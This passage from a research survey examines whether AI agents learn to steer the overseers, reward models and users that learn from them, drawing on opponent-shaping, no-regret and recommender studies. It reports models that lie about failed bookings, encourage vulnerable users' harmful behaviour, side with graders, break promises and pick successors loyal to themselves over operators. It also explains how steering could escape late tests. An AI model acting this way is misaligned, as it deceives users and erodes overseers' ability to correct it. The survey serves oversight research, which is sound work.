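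**Beliefs instead of parameters.** Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) prove in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* that the gradient splits into a direct term and a shaping term for any internal state of the other party that changes smoothly with the agent's parameters. They use the other party's belief about the agent's hidden role in a game, which they model with Bayes' rule. For example, a judge might think an agent is equally likely to be an expert or a bluffer. If an expert would give a certain answer 80% of the time and a bluffer 40% of the time, hearing that answer raises the judge's probability of "expert" to 2/3. Such a belief is only a few numbers, so an agent can differentiate through several updates in a row.

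This version looks best suited to human raters, since testers can ask people what they believe but cannot read their parameters. Its weakness is that errors in the model of the rater's beliefs accumulate. Sane and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the predicted belief that grows in proportion to the number of updates. Their bound on the error in the gradient grows faster, and is larger when the observer is nearly certain of something. In one game, agents that looked three updates ahead won 20.5% of the time and agents that looked five ahead won 6.6%, compared with 10.1% for agents with no shaping term. The first figure has a standard error of 13.8 percentage points, so these results only weakly support a shorter horizon.

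### Why influence on actions is not enough

Other research on multi-agent learning measures influence more simply, by its effect on what another agent does next. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare agent j's probabilities for its next action, given what agent k did, with the average of those probabilities over everything k might have done:

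influence of k on j = D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ Σ p(aⱼ | ã, s) · p(ã | s), over k's possible actions ã ].

Here s is the situation j faces, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaging this over many situations gives the mutual information between the two agents' actions, or how much one action reveals about the other.

The calculation holds j's policy fixed, so it leaves out learning. Suppose an agent gives warm and plain answers equally often, and a frozen judge passes every warm answer and fails every plain one. The mutual information is one bit per answer, the maximum for two verdicts, although the judge learns nothing. Suppose another judge passes both kinds of answer today but trains on them overnight, and will fail plain answers tomorrow if it has seen enough warm ones. Today's mutual information is zero, even though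 the agent's answers today determine whether plain answers pass tomorrow.

Related measures have the same gap. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes its measure as influence on other agents' learning, but the formula covers only how one agent affects another's next state in the game. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how much one agent's reward depends on which policy the other follows, but it uses saved policies that no longer learn.

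Testers could close the gap by treating the overseer's parameters as its state. This would let them measure influence on learning, but the measure would belong with the second view. Mutual information does not show whether a change favoured the agent, or whether the agent would have behaved differently without that change.

Jaques and colleagues give a reason to worry less about influence through messages. The listener in their experiments learns from its own reward, so it can ignore any message that does not help it. If overseers in general could do the same, a good learner would be hard to steer against its own interests, but the theory of repeated games shows that this protection is incomplete.

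### How far an agent can steer a good learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game between an optimiser and a learner. The learner uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that over many rounds it does almost as well, on average, as if it had played its best single action throughout. The optimiser's benchmark is the Stackelberg value, V, which is what it would earn per round if it committed in advance to a mix of actions and the learner then chose its best reply.

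The optimiser can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to V against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. To do so, it plays its Stackelberg mix, adjusted slightly to make the intended reply strictly the learner's best. Every other reply then gives the learner a lower expected payoff, so a no-regret learner can choose other replies only in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

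A made-up game between an agent and its overseer shows what this can mean:

| | Overseer grades leniently | Overseer grades strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | Agent 2, overseer 1 | Agent 0, overseer 0 |
| Flashy answer | Agent 3, overseer 0 | Agent 1, overseer 1 |

In any round, a flashy answer earns the agent 1 more than a careful one, whether the overseer grades strictly or leniently. If the agent always gives flashy answers, the overseer learns to be strict, and the agent and overseer each earn 1 per round. But if 51% of the answers are careful, lenient grading earns the overseer 0.51 per round and strict grading only 0.49, so it learns to be lenient. The agent then earns an average of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49 per round.

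The overseer's payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.51, yet it has no regret, because no other fixed way of grading would have done better on the answers it saw. Regret doesn't account for the different answers the agent might have given under stricter grading. In this game, the agent steers with its careful answers, since each one reduces its immediate payoff by 1 and benefits it only through what the overseer learns. A tester who looked only for bad outputs would therefore miss the steering.

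The Stackelberg value V is 2.5 here, and the agent cannot average more than that in the long run. Deng and colleagues prove that V is a ceiling when the learner has only two actions, when one player's gain is always the other's loss, or when the learner has no swap regret. Having no swap regret is a stricter standard, which applies to each of the learner's actions separately. For example, across all the rounds in which the learner graded leniently, no other action would have done much better.

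Many standard algorithms fall short of this. Mean-based learners almost always choose an action whose total payoff so far is close to the best. In some games where such a learner has three actions, the optimiser can earn more than V per round for as long as the game lasts. The learner's running totals largely determine its next choice, and the optimiser can manipulate those totals through its own play.

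A reward model that developers refit to all its past comparisons is a little like a mean-based learner, since a large stock of old data can outweigh recent evidence. The analogy is loose, because a reward model does not choose among a few actions to maximise a payoff. Still, the theorem on swap regret suggests checking the overseer's accuracy separately on answers it scores highly and answers it scores poorly as a precaution, because a good overall average could hide a large error in one group.

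The guarantee of V also assumes that the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs. Suppose the overseer in the example gains 4 instead of 1 from being strict with a flashy answer. It would then learn to be lenient only if at least 80% of answers were careful. An agent that still gave 51% careful answers would face strict grading and earn 0.49 per round, less than half of what it would get from flashy answers alone. The agent could experiment to find the threshold, but the no-regret guarantee is about long-run averages and puts little constraint on how the learner responds over any short stretch. An agent can influence an overseer without knowing anything about it, but it needs some information about what the overseer is learning to do, from training or elsewhere, to steer it profitably.

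## Whether steering arises without being designed in

An agent may never learn to exploit its overseer's learning, even when it would gain from doing so. In the game of careful and flashy answers, each careful answer lowers the agent's immediate reward by 1 and benefits the agent only after the overseer has become lenient. The ordinary policy gradient credits each answer only with its own grade, so it would seem to teach the agent to give flashy answers.

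One view is that an agent will steer only if it is trained on rewards that include those it earns after the overseer has updated. Developers could then avoid steering by not training agents that way. The opposing view is that ordinary training is enough to produce steering, because later rewards influence it in ways that nobody planned. If that is right, every overseer that keeps learning needs testing, however short-term the agent's stated objective is.

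### Agents built to shape a learner

LOLA agents look one update ahead and need to know how the other agent learns. In 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues removed both limits with model-free opponent shaping, or M-FOS, which puts one game inside another. In the inner game, two agents play an ordinary episode, such as a series of prisoner's dilemmas, and the other agent then updates its parameters. Each inner episode is a single move in the outer game, and a full run of the outer game, called a trial, can span the other agent's entire learning run. M-FOS chooses a policy for each inner episode and learns from the reward summed over the trial, so a loss in the first episode is worthwhile if it leads to larger gains in the tenth.

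The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that the method, M-FOS, needs only to play against the other agent, without access to its internals. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS earned more per round against every other algorithm in the comparison than the −1 that constant mutual cooperation yields. It still averaged −0.71 against an extra opponent that could see its next policy in advance and take enough learning steps to find a near-optimal reply. M-FOS punished every defection but rewarded cooperation only most of the time, so the opponent did best by always cooperating while M-FOS took the larger share. When the researchers rewarded M-FOS for both players' average payoff, it led its opponents to cooperate fully.

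*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applies this design to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and each chose its move by writing a single token. A trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after every episode and saw only the previous round. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, and its prompt included a running count of every outcome so far, which indirectly showed how the learner was changing. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

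| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0, so the shaper came close to the maximum. It averaged 3.97 in further runs against learners that began with three different tendencies to cooperate. The learner could have guaranteed itself 1 per round by always defecting, but its own training left it with 0.1. Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt. Players do best in that game if both hunt the stag, but pairs of ordinary learners usually ended up hunting hares.

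The shaper might have succeeded because it had more information than the learner. To test this, the researchers gave an ordinary learner a running count of the outcomes in the current episode. The learner gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken it beat its opponent 2.60 to 1.38, but when the researchers relabelled the opponent's moves, which changed how play began, it lost 1.00 to 3.00 in every run. Its apparent advantage had come from a favourable start. Extra information about the current episode was not enough to produce shaping.

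The prisoner's dilemma result also shows that a late test could easily miss steering. By the end of training, the shaper was defecting in almost every round, as a short-sighted agent would against a cooperator. The steering had happened earlier, when the shaper cooperated often enough to keep the learner cooperating. A tester who froze the learner at the end of training would see the shaper keep defecting and might wrongly conclude that it had not steered the learner.

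Researchers are also applying other shaping methods to language models. For example, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method based on products of advantages to models that negotiate in ordinary language.

### When the other agent stops learning

An earlier study, unlike the ShapeLLM experiments, included learners that stopped learning partway. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified M-FOS into a single network called SHAPER, whose memory lasts for a whole trial. They trained it in the prisoner's dilemma against ordinary learners, then tested it against learners that stopped updating after two episodes, which it had not encountered in training. Once the other agent's policy is fixed, it can no longer be shaped, so the best course is to exploit it.

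SHAPER adapted to the change by switching to defection, which is the best response whether an opponent always cooperates or always defects. It averaged −0.8 per round, while a shaper without this memory did not adapt and averaged −1.25.

This would be a convenient test for steering, because testers could stop an overseer's updates without warning and watch whether the agent's behaviour changed. A change would be informative, but an agent whose behaviour stayed the same could still be steering. The shaper without memory had also learned to shape, earning −1.0 per round in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, compared with −2.0 for pairs of ordinary learners. Its behaviour did not change when the updates stopped because it could not detect the stop. Testers would have to keep training such an agent against the frozen overseer before its behaviour could reveal anything.

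Khan and colleagues also found that competence can be mistaken for shaping. In a game where two agents collect coins on a grid, experienced agents picked up all the coins before a new co-player could reach them, so the co-player earned no reward to learn from. They recommend first checking that a new learner can learn at all against a skilled agent that was never trained to shape. In a harder grid game, SHAPER restricted its co-player more selectively. It began each trial by collecting almost all the coins, especially those that stood for defection, which left the co-player mainly coins that stood for cooperation. The co-player earned some reward with these and learned to prefer them. An agent in online RLHF has a similar power over its overseer when it writes both answers that a rater compares.

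### Ordinary training over a long enough episode

All these shapers used a training method designed to produce shaping. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that shaping can appear without such a method. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode, and each learned by standard reinforcement learning to maximise its own reward over the episode. Half of an agent's episodes were against another learning agent, and half were against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. The agents could see everything that had happened in the episode but were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

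The agents learned to cooperate with one another. They went back to mutual defection if the researchers told them who their opponent was or removed the simple strategies from training.

Weis and colleagues explain this by building up the result in stages. They first trained an agent only against the simple strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during an episode and adjust its play, so it was learning within the episode even when its weights stayed fixed. They then froze those weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, using the first agent's tendency to adjust to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

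The frozen agent in the second stage is much like a language-model judge that keeps notes on earlier answers or reads a long conversation before grading it. Such a judge learns without changing its weights. If an agent's training adds up the grades from the whole conversation, those grades already include the effects of what the judge has learned, and no special method is necessary. The two sides of the dispute are therefore closer than they look, because ordinary training spans the overseer's updates whenever the overseer learns within the period over which training sums the reward. Testers who freeze a judge's weights also need to hold its notes and context fixed, since the judge can still learn from them.

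### Short-sighted learners that look ahead

The harder case is an agent trained only on immediate reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied whether such an agent can still learn to change its own future. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change a learner's behaviour causes in its own input data. One example is an overseer changing its grading after seeing an agent's outputs.

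They distinguish three things that people may mean by saying that a learner has an incentive to do something:

- The incentive is **present** if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is **revealed** to the learner if, with enough capacity and experience, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance.
- It is **pursued** if the learner actually behaves that way.

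An incentive is hidden if it is present but not revealed. A causal diagram can help determine whether an incentive is present, but whether it is revealed depends on the learning algorithm, which developers can change without changing the objective. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the task is too hard for it, so the absence of such behavior on a difficult task proves little. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals.

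The first is a prediction task. At each step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both average zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ², or 0 if the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5. The loss is the squared error, so predicting 0 for both numbers minimizes the expected loss at the current step. Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ raises that expected loss by about 0.25 but lowers the expected loss at the next step by σ². If σ² is larger than 0.25, the learner can do better over time by making a worse prediction now to make its next task easier. A learner fails the test to the extent that it does this.

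The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 1/2 more on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one. But cooperating earns it 1 more on the next step, so constant cooperation yields 0 per step and constant defection yields −1/2. The researchers set the weight on future rewards to zero, so an agent that behaves as intended will defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. Cooperation has the same structure as steering an overseer, since the agent gives up some reward now to improve the rewards available later.

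Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and makes small random changes to every learner's settings. Each learner still trained on the same short-sighted objective, but many now failed. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between copying.

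This happens because the copying step selects learners by a score that depends on their earlier behaviour. A learner's own updates push it towards defection. But a learner that happens to cooperate steadily scores 0, while steady defectors score −1/2, so population-based training copies the cooperator. A larger population is more likely to contain a steady cooperator, and a shorter interval between copying steps gives more chances to copy it.

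Some learners failed even when T, the number of steps the score covered, was 1. Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, and they tested each alone. The first is a longer time horizon. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. The second is correlation. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation tends to occur alongside good rewards even though it lowers the reward on the step when it happens.

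The test of the second mechanism used Q-learning, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. The learner estimates each action's value by averaging the rewards that action has earned, then takes the action with the higher estimate, except for occasional random moves. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. In practice the learner mostly repeats its previous move, so most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, while a run of defections earns 1/2 on the first move and −1/2 on each later one. The two estimates can then stay nearly equal, and in 3 of 5 runs the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

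Over 30 runs, which include those five, Q-learning failed 10 times. It always learned to defect unless it began from a contrived starting point, with one invented memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2 and an initial state of cooperation. The experiment shows that correlation alone can produce far-sighted behaviour, but the failure rate can't be used to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere.

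Standard RLHF should be less exposed to this second mechanism, because it compares each reply's grade with the average for that prompt, and a general rise in grades normally raises both. Q-learning went wrong because it compared rewards for cooperating, which came mostly from periods when rewards were generally high, with rewards for defecting, which came mostly from periods when they were low. Developers could make the same mistake when choosing between finished models if each model's score came from an overseer that had learned from that model's outputs.

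### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy. Cooperating no longer raises a learner's score relative to its rivals', so population-based training stops favouring it. In both unit tests, swapping cut the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners with no outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in one condition with ten learners and an interval of one step. With swapping, no Q-learning run ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

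Developers could try the same thing with overseers by training several agents alongside several reward models and rotating the pairs. Each agent's outputs would then train a reward model that would next grade a different agent. The remedy assumes that the copies do not affect one another. It would fail if developers pooled all the comparisons to train a single reward model, because each agent would again be graded by a model that had learned from its outputs.

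Swapping also did not help in a more realistic simulation, a news site much like the one on which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested path-specific objectives. Here too, users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who liked the top story also became more likely to return. These effects guaranteed some drift, so the experiment tested whether population-based training, which selected recommenders by their accuracy, would increase it.

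Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, usually until a single type dominated. Context swapping made no significant difference to these results. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the site diverged, so a policy that worked well on one could be wrong for another. Reward models trained on different agents' outputs might diverge in the same way.

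Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training increased drift only above 60% accuracy, and was associated with slightly less drift below that. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. This fits the worry that a weak agent may pass a test that its stronger successor would fail. But the threshold may not measure skill alone. Accuracy is partly a result of drift here, because a site with one type of user is easy to predict.

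Developers run a slow version of this outer loop whenever they train several candidate models, release some of them and keep the one that does best with users. Because users and reward models learn from each release, this selection can reward a model for changes it caused in its overseers. This selection pressure is probably weak now, because population-based training caused failures most readily with large populations and frequent copying, whereas Meta, for example, released only eight versions of its chat model. The pressure would grow if developers automated the process and used many more candidates.

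### Language models trained on user feedback

The learners in the unit tests have one or two parameters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a model much closer to a commercial chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated each conversation good or bad. They trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations from the trained model, and repeated the process several times.

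The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one scenario, it tried to book a trip using a tool that returned an error the user could not see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, it acted as a therapist for users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and who rated it well if it agreed. It learned to encourage them.

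Since few real users would reward such advice, the researchers reduced the share who did. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model still learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the vulnerable users from clues in their background information, even when that information did not describe them as gullible. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored about the same as before training.

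Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data did little in the therapy scenario, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking instead.

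Most of this behaviour exploits fixed weaknesses in the evaluators rather than steering their learning. In the therapy scenario, and in a similar one about politics, the model replies once and the user rates the reply. The simulated users have fixed weights and instructions, so nothing the model writes to one user changes how the next one rates it. The model therefore learned the behaviour from evaluators that were not learning.

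The two longer scenarios are less clear. The lie about the booking changes what the user believes, but not how the user judges a chatbot. In the other scenario, a user asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking. If the user goes ahead, the simulation gives them a pleasant experience, and they may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The first reply changes the evaluator's state, and training reinforces that reply because better ratings follow. This meets the definition of steering within a conversation, but only because the researchers wrote the pleasant experience into the simulation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

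A comparison of short and long horizons would have been more useful for this dispute, but the main experiments used conversations of one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs with up to ten exchanges, Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour. However, training was unstable, and they suspect their method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon, so the result provides little evidence for either side.

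The study weakens the argument that steering strategies might be too rare for ordinary training to discover by trial and error. The model began with safety training against most of the harmful behaviour and found it anyway, even when it worked with only one user in 50. The result also suggests that measuring steering by retraining the overseer could understate it. If an agent changed only 2% of its raters, an average over all raters would show a fiftieth of the effect on those it changed.

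### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

An agent that understood its situation well enough might also steer without having been rewarded for it in training. It would need to know that a grader exists and learns from the agent's outputs, and it would need to care about its later grades. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured something close to this concern for later grades. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

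To measure this, they changed the beliefs. They trained a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer one style of Python code and the company's leadership another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks. For a feature f,

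gap = R(grader prefers f, leadership prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, leadership prefers f),

where R is the rate at which the model's work has the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The method needs two parties with conflicting preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too, and do it to please them. The researchers convey the preferences through documents rather than in the prompt because models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

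The method was checked on three models that had each been trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks the gap correctly identified that party each time. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an ordinary model, and 86 for a version of it that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests.

The main results concern versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training, while its preferences between other parties changed little. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish the work only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after seeing documents that said the grader rewards finishing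 the task, and 9% of the time after seeing documents that said it rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's rate before it saw any documents was close to 87%, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model attend to its grader, but it is not evidence of steering. A reward-seeking model changes its own behaviour to suit the grader, rather than changing the grader as a steering agent does. Steering also doesn't require reward-seeking. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), points out that a model can cheat by habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without considering how it will be graded. An agent could similarly pick up a habit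 that steers its overseer.

The method could be adapted to test for steering directly. One copy of a model would learn from documents that its grader is regularly retrained on the model's outputs, while another copy would learn that the grader never changes. The grader's current preferences would be the same in both sets of documents. If the two copies behaved differently, this would suggest that the model takes its grader's learning into account. This design would also reduce the problem in the tests of GPT-4's intentions, where stating a fact in the prompt could change behaviour for unrelated reasons. No published study appears to have tried this.

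### Choosing what another model learns

A model may also want to shape another learner for reasons unrelated to reward. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on short statements about what "I" refers to when the model uses it. In different versions, "I" referred to the model's weights, the process now running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wishes and described no actions.

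The researchers then asked each version to set up the training of a more capable successor. In one scenario, the successor's training data contained six groups of examples, each teaching a different idea of what "I" means. The model could keep the groups equal or raise one to half of the data. The trained versions raised the group that matched their own idea in 67% to 88% of responses. The untrained models also raised some group 67% of the time, so they were already willing to tilt the data, and the training mainly determined which group they raised.

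In another scenario, the model chose whether its successor would follow the human operator, answer to the model, or be trained as the model's continuation. The untrained models chose the operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose continuation in 43% to 48% of responses, compared with about 10% for versions that identified with their weights or the running process.

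This result shows that a model can come to favour shaping another learner in a particular direction without being rewarded for it. It is not steering as defined here, because the successor does not grade the model and no later reward is at stake. The evidence is limited, since the models only picked from a list of options in a single exchange, and Hao and Ho trained each version once. The models were also offered a choice of training data, which is very different from discovering that their ordinary answers can shape another learner.

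### A learning overseer and a frozen one

The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to train the same agent twice, once against an overseer that learns from its outputs and once against an overseer that does not. None of the studies above did this with a language model and a reward model. As explained earlier, freezing the overseer at its starting point would change even a myopic agent's behaviour. A recording avoids this problem:

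1. Train an agent against a learning overseer, and save a copy of the overseer after each update.
2. Train a second agent from the same starting point against the saved copies, switching from one to the next on the original schedule.
3. Compare the two agents' outputs throughout training.

The second agent faces the same changes in grading as the first, but its outputs cannot affect them. A myopic agent would therefore end up with the same outputs in both runs, but an anticipating agent would not.

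Researchers could repeat the pair of runs under several kinds of training. The first would credit each answer only for its own grade and update the overseer after grading, so that no part of the shaping term entered the calculation. Others would add up grades over several updates, or train many candidates and keep those that scored best after the overseer had learned. If the two agents differed only under the other kinds, steering would require training that spans the overseer's updates. If they differed under the first, ordinary training would be enough to produce steering.

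Each pair would need several random seeds, because two training runs can differ by chance. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with stronger agents, since a weak one might fail to pursue an incentive that its training had revealed. They would also have to compare the agents while the overseer was still changing, because ShapeLLM's shaper looked like any other defector by the time its opponent had learned to cooperate.

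## Which baseline to compare with: evidence from recommender systems

Developers can save copies of a reward model and replay them later, but they cannot do this when the overseer is the user of a recommender system. Users' tastes change as they get older, meet new people and follow the news, whether or not a recommender is involved. Any estimate of the recommender's influence therefore depends on a baseline, which is an estimate of how their tastes would have changed without it.

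Suppose a user's interest in cooking videos rises from 1.0 to 1.5 over a year on a site with a recommender. That interest would have risen to 1.3 if the site had picked videos at random, and to 1.2 without the site. The recommender's effect is then 0.5 compared with the user's original interest, 0.2 compared with random videos, and 0.3 compared with no site. All three figures are correct, but only the first can be calculated without estimating what would have happened otherwise, and it includes changes that the recommender didn't cause.

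### Forecasting how a new recommender would change its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate these changes before a company deploys a recommender. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the user picks as another list, xₜ. The value of the item to the user is xₜ·uₜ, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Nobody observes uₜ directly, so the method has to infer it:

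1. Collect logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what users picked.
2. Assume a choice model, which is a rule linking preferences to choices. In the paper, the chance of picking item x is proportional to how common x is among the items shown, multiplied by exp(β x·u). A larger β means a less random user.
3. Train a neural network to read a user's history and output a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. Training adjusts the network until these preferences, fed through the choice model, predict the user's actual choices.
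4. Simulate the new recommender. The network estimates the user's preferences, the recommender offers some items, and the choice model picks one. The program adds this step to the user's history and repeats the process. Many such runs give a forecast of how preferences would change.
5. Compare the forecast with a set of "safe" shifts.

In the last step, designers list some changes they have reason to trust and treat large departures from them as a reason to investigate, so they don't have to define a bad change. Carroll and colleagues tried two safe baselines, the user's initial preferences and what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, natural shifts would be the changes in someone who could see all the available content and choose freely from it. No such person exists, so they substituted a recommender that shows items at random. This still differs from having no system, because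 people who use a random recommender spend time on the site and see what it offers.

The measure of departure from the safe course is

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)], over all time steps t.

It compares how much users value the items they picked with how much they would have valued the same items if their preferences had followed the safe course.

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues used simulated users. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and every user started near 130°. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy more easily. They chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° and especially near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those directions. The training data came from 10,000 logged histories of ten steps each, with a quarter held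 back for checking.

The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with a long-horizon one, which used reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement. They also trained a penalised version of each, with extra reward for items that users would have valued under the two safe baselines. The table gives average totals when they used the true rules of the simulation. The last column is D for the random baseline, calculated as the second column minus the fourth.

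| Recommender | Value by users' actual preferences | Value by their initial preferences | Value by their preferences under a random recommender | D, random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users picked items that, on average, they would have disliked if their preferences had followed either safe course. The penalty almost eliminated this mismatch but reduced engagement by 30%.

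A positive D does not establish steering. The myopic recommender has a D of 3.70 although its training gave it no credit for later engagement. Like the myopic agent in the earlier numerical example, it gained from a shift it had not aimed at. The difference between the myopic and long-horizon recommenders is better evidence, because they were trained for different horizons in the same simulated world. The long-horizon recommender moved users further because doing so raised its later reward, which fits the definition of steering. But Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where manipulation would increase reward, so the result shows that a recommender can learn to raise its reward by changing its users, but does not show that commercial recommenders do so. Other simulations have the same limitation, including the news site described earlier and a study by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple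 Q-learning recommender learned to polarise its users (described in Sparr, 2022, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*).

D also isn't a true distance, because it can be negative. With initial preferences as the baseline, the penalised long-horizon recommender scores 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. Its items suited users' old tastes better than their current ones, so a recommender could score well by catering to the old ones.

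A real company would not know the true rules and would have to rely on the learned model, which was less reliable. Carroll and colleagues trained long-horizon recommenders inside the learned model and scored them by adding up the three kinds of value in the table. Under the learned model, the unpenalised recommender scored 7.17 and the penalised one 15.15, while their true scores were 3.36 and 15.52. The ranking was correct, but the manipulative recommender's score was more than twice its true value. Such an overestimate is worrying, and it may occur because a manipulative recommender takes users furthest from anything in the logs. Errors in the choice model were less of a problem. When the researchers supplied a wrong one, the estimates of preferences stayed close to the best possible, and the mistake showed up as worse predictions of users' choices.

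### When the standard of judgement changes too

Even a perfect forecast would not settle which of a person's successive preferences a system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this question using a modified version of the standard model of reinforcement learning. The standard model has one fixed reward function. In theirs, the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how they judge events, and each possible θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action a can change both the state of the world, s, and the person, according to the probabilities

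T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The baseline is an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction),

so that the person's cognitive states are likely to follow a different course. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it has such an effect. This is broader than the control incentive of a causal diagram, because it includes influence that is only a side effect.

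In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him gives a higher total than doing nothing from the third step on. The system should never show him this material by his original standards but should always show it by his later ones, so no policy is best by both. We can't tell from the ratings which standards are right, because the same numbers could describe someone who dreads taking up the piano and then comes to love it.

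Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise.

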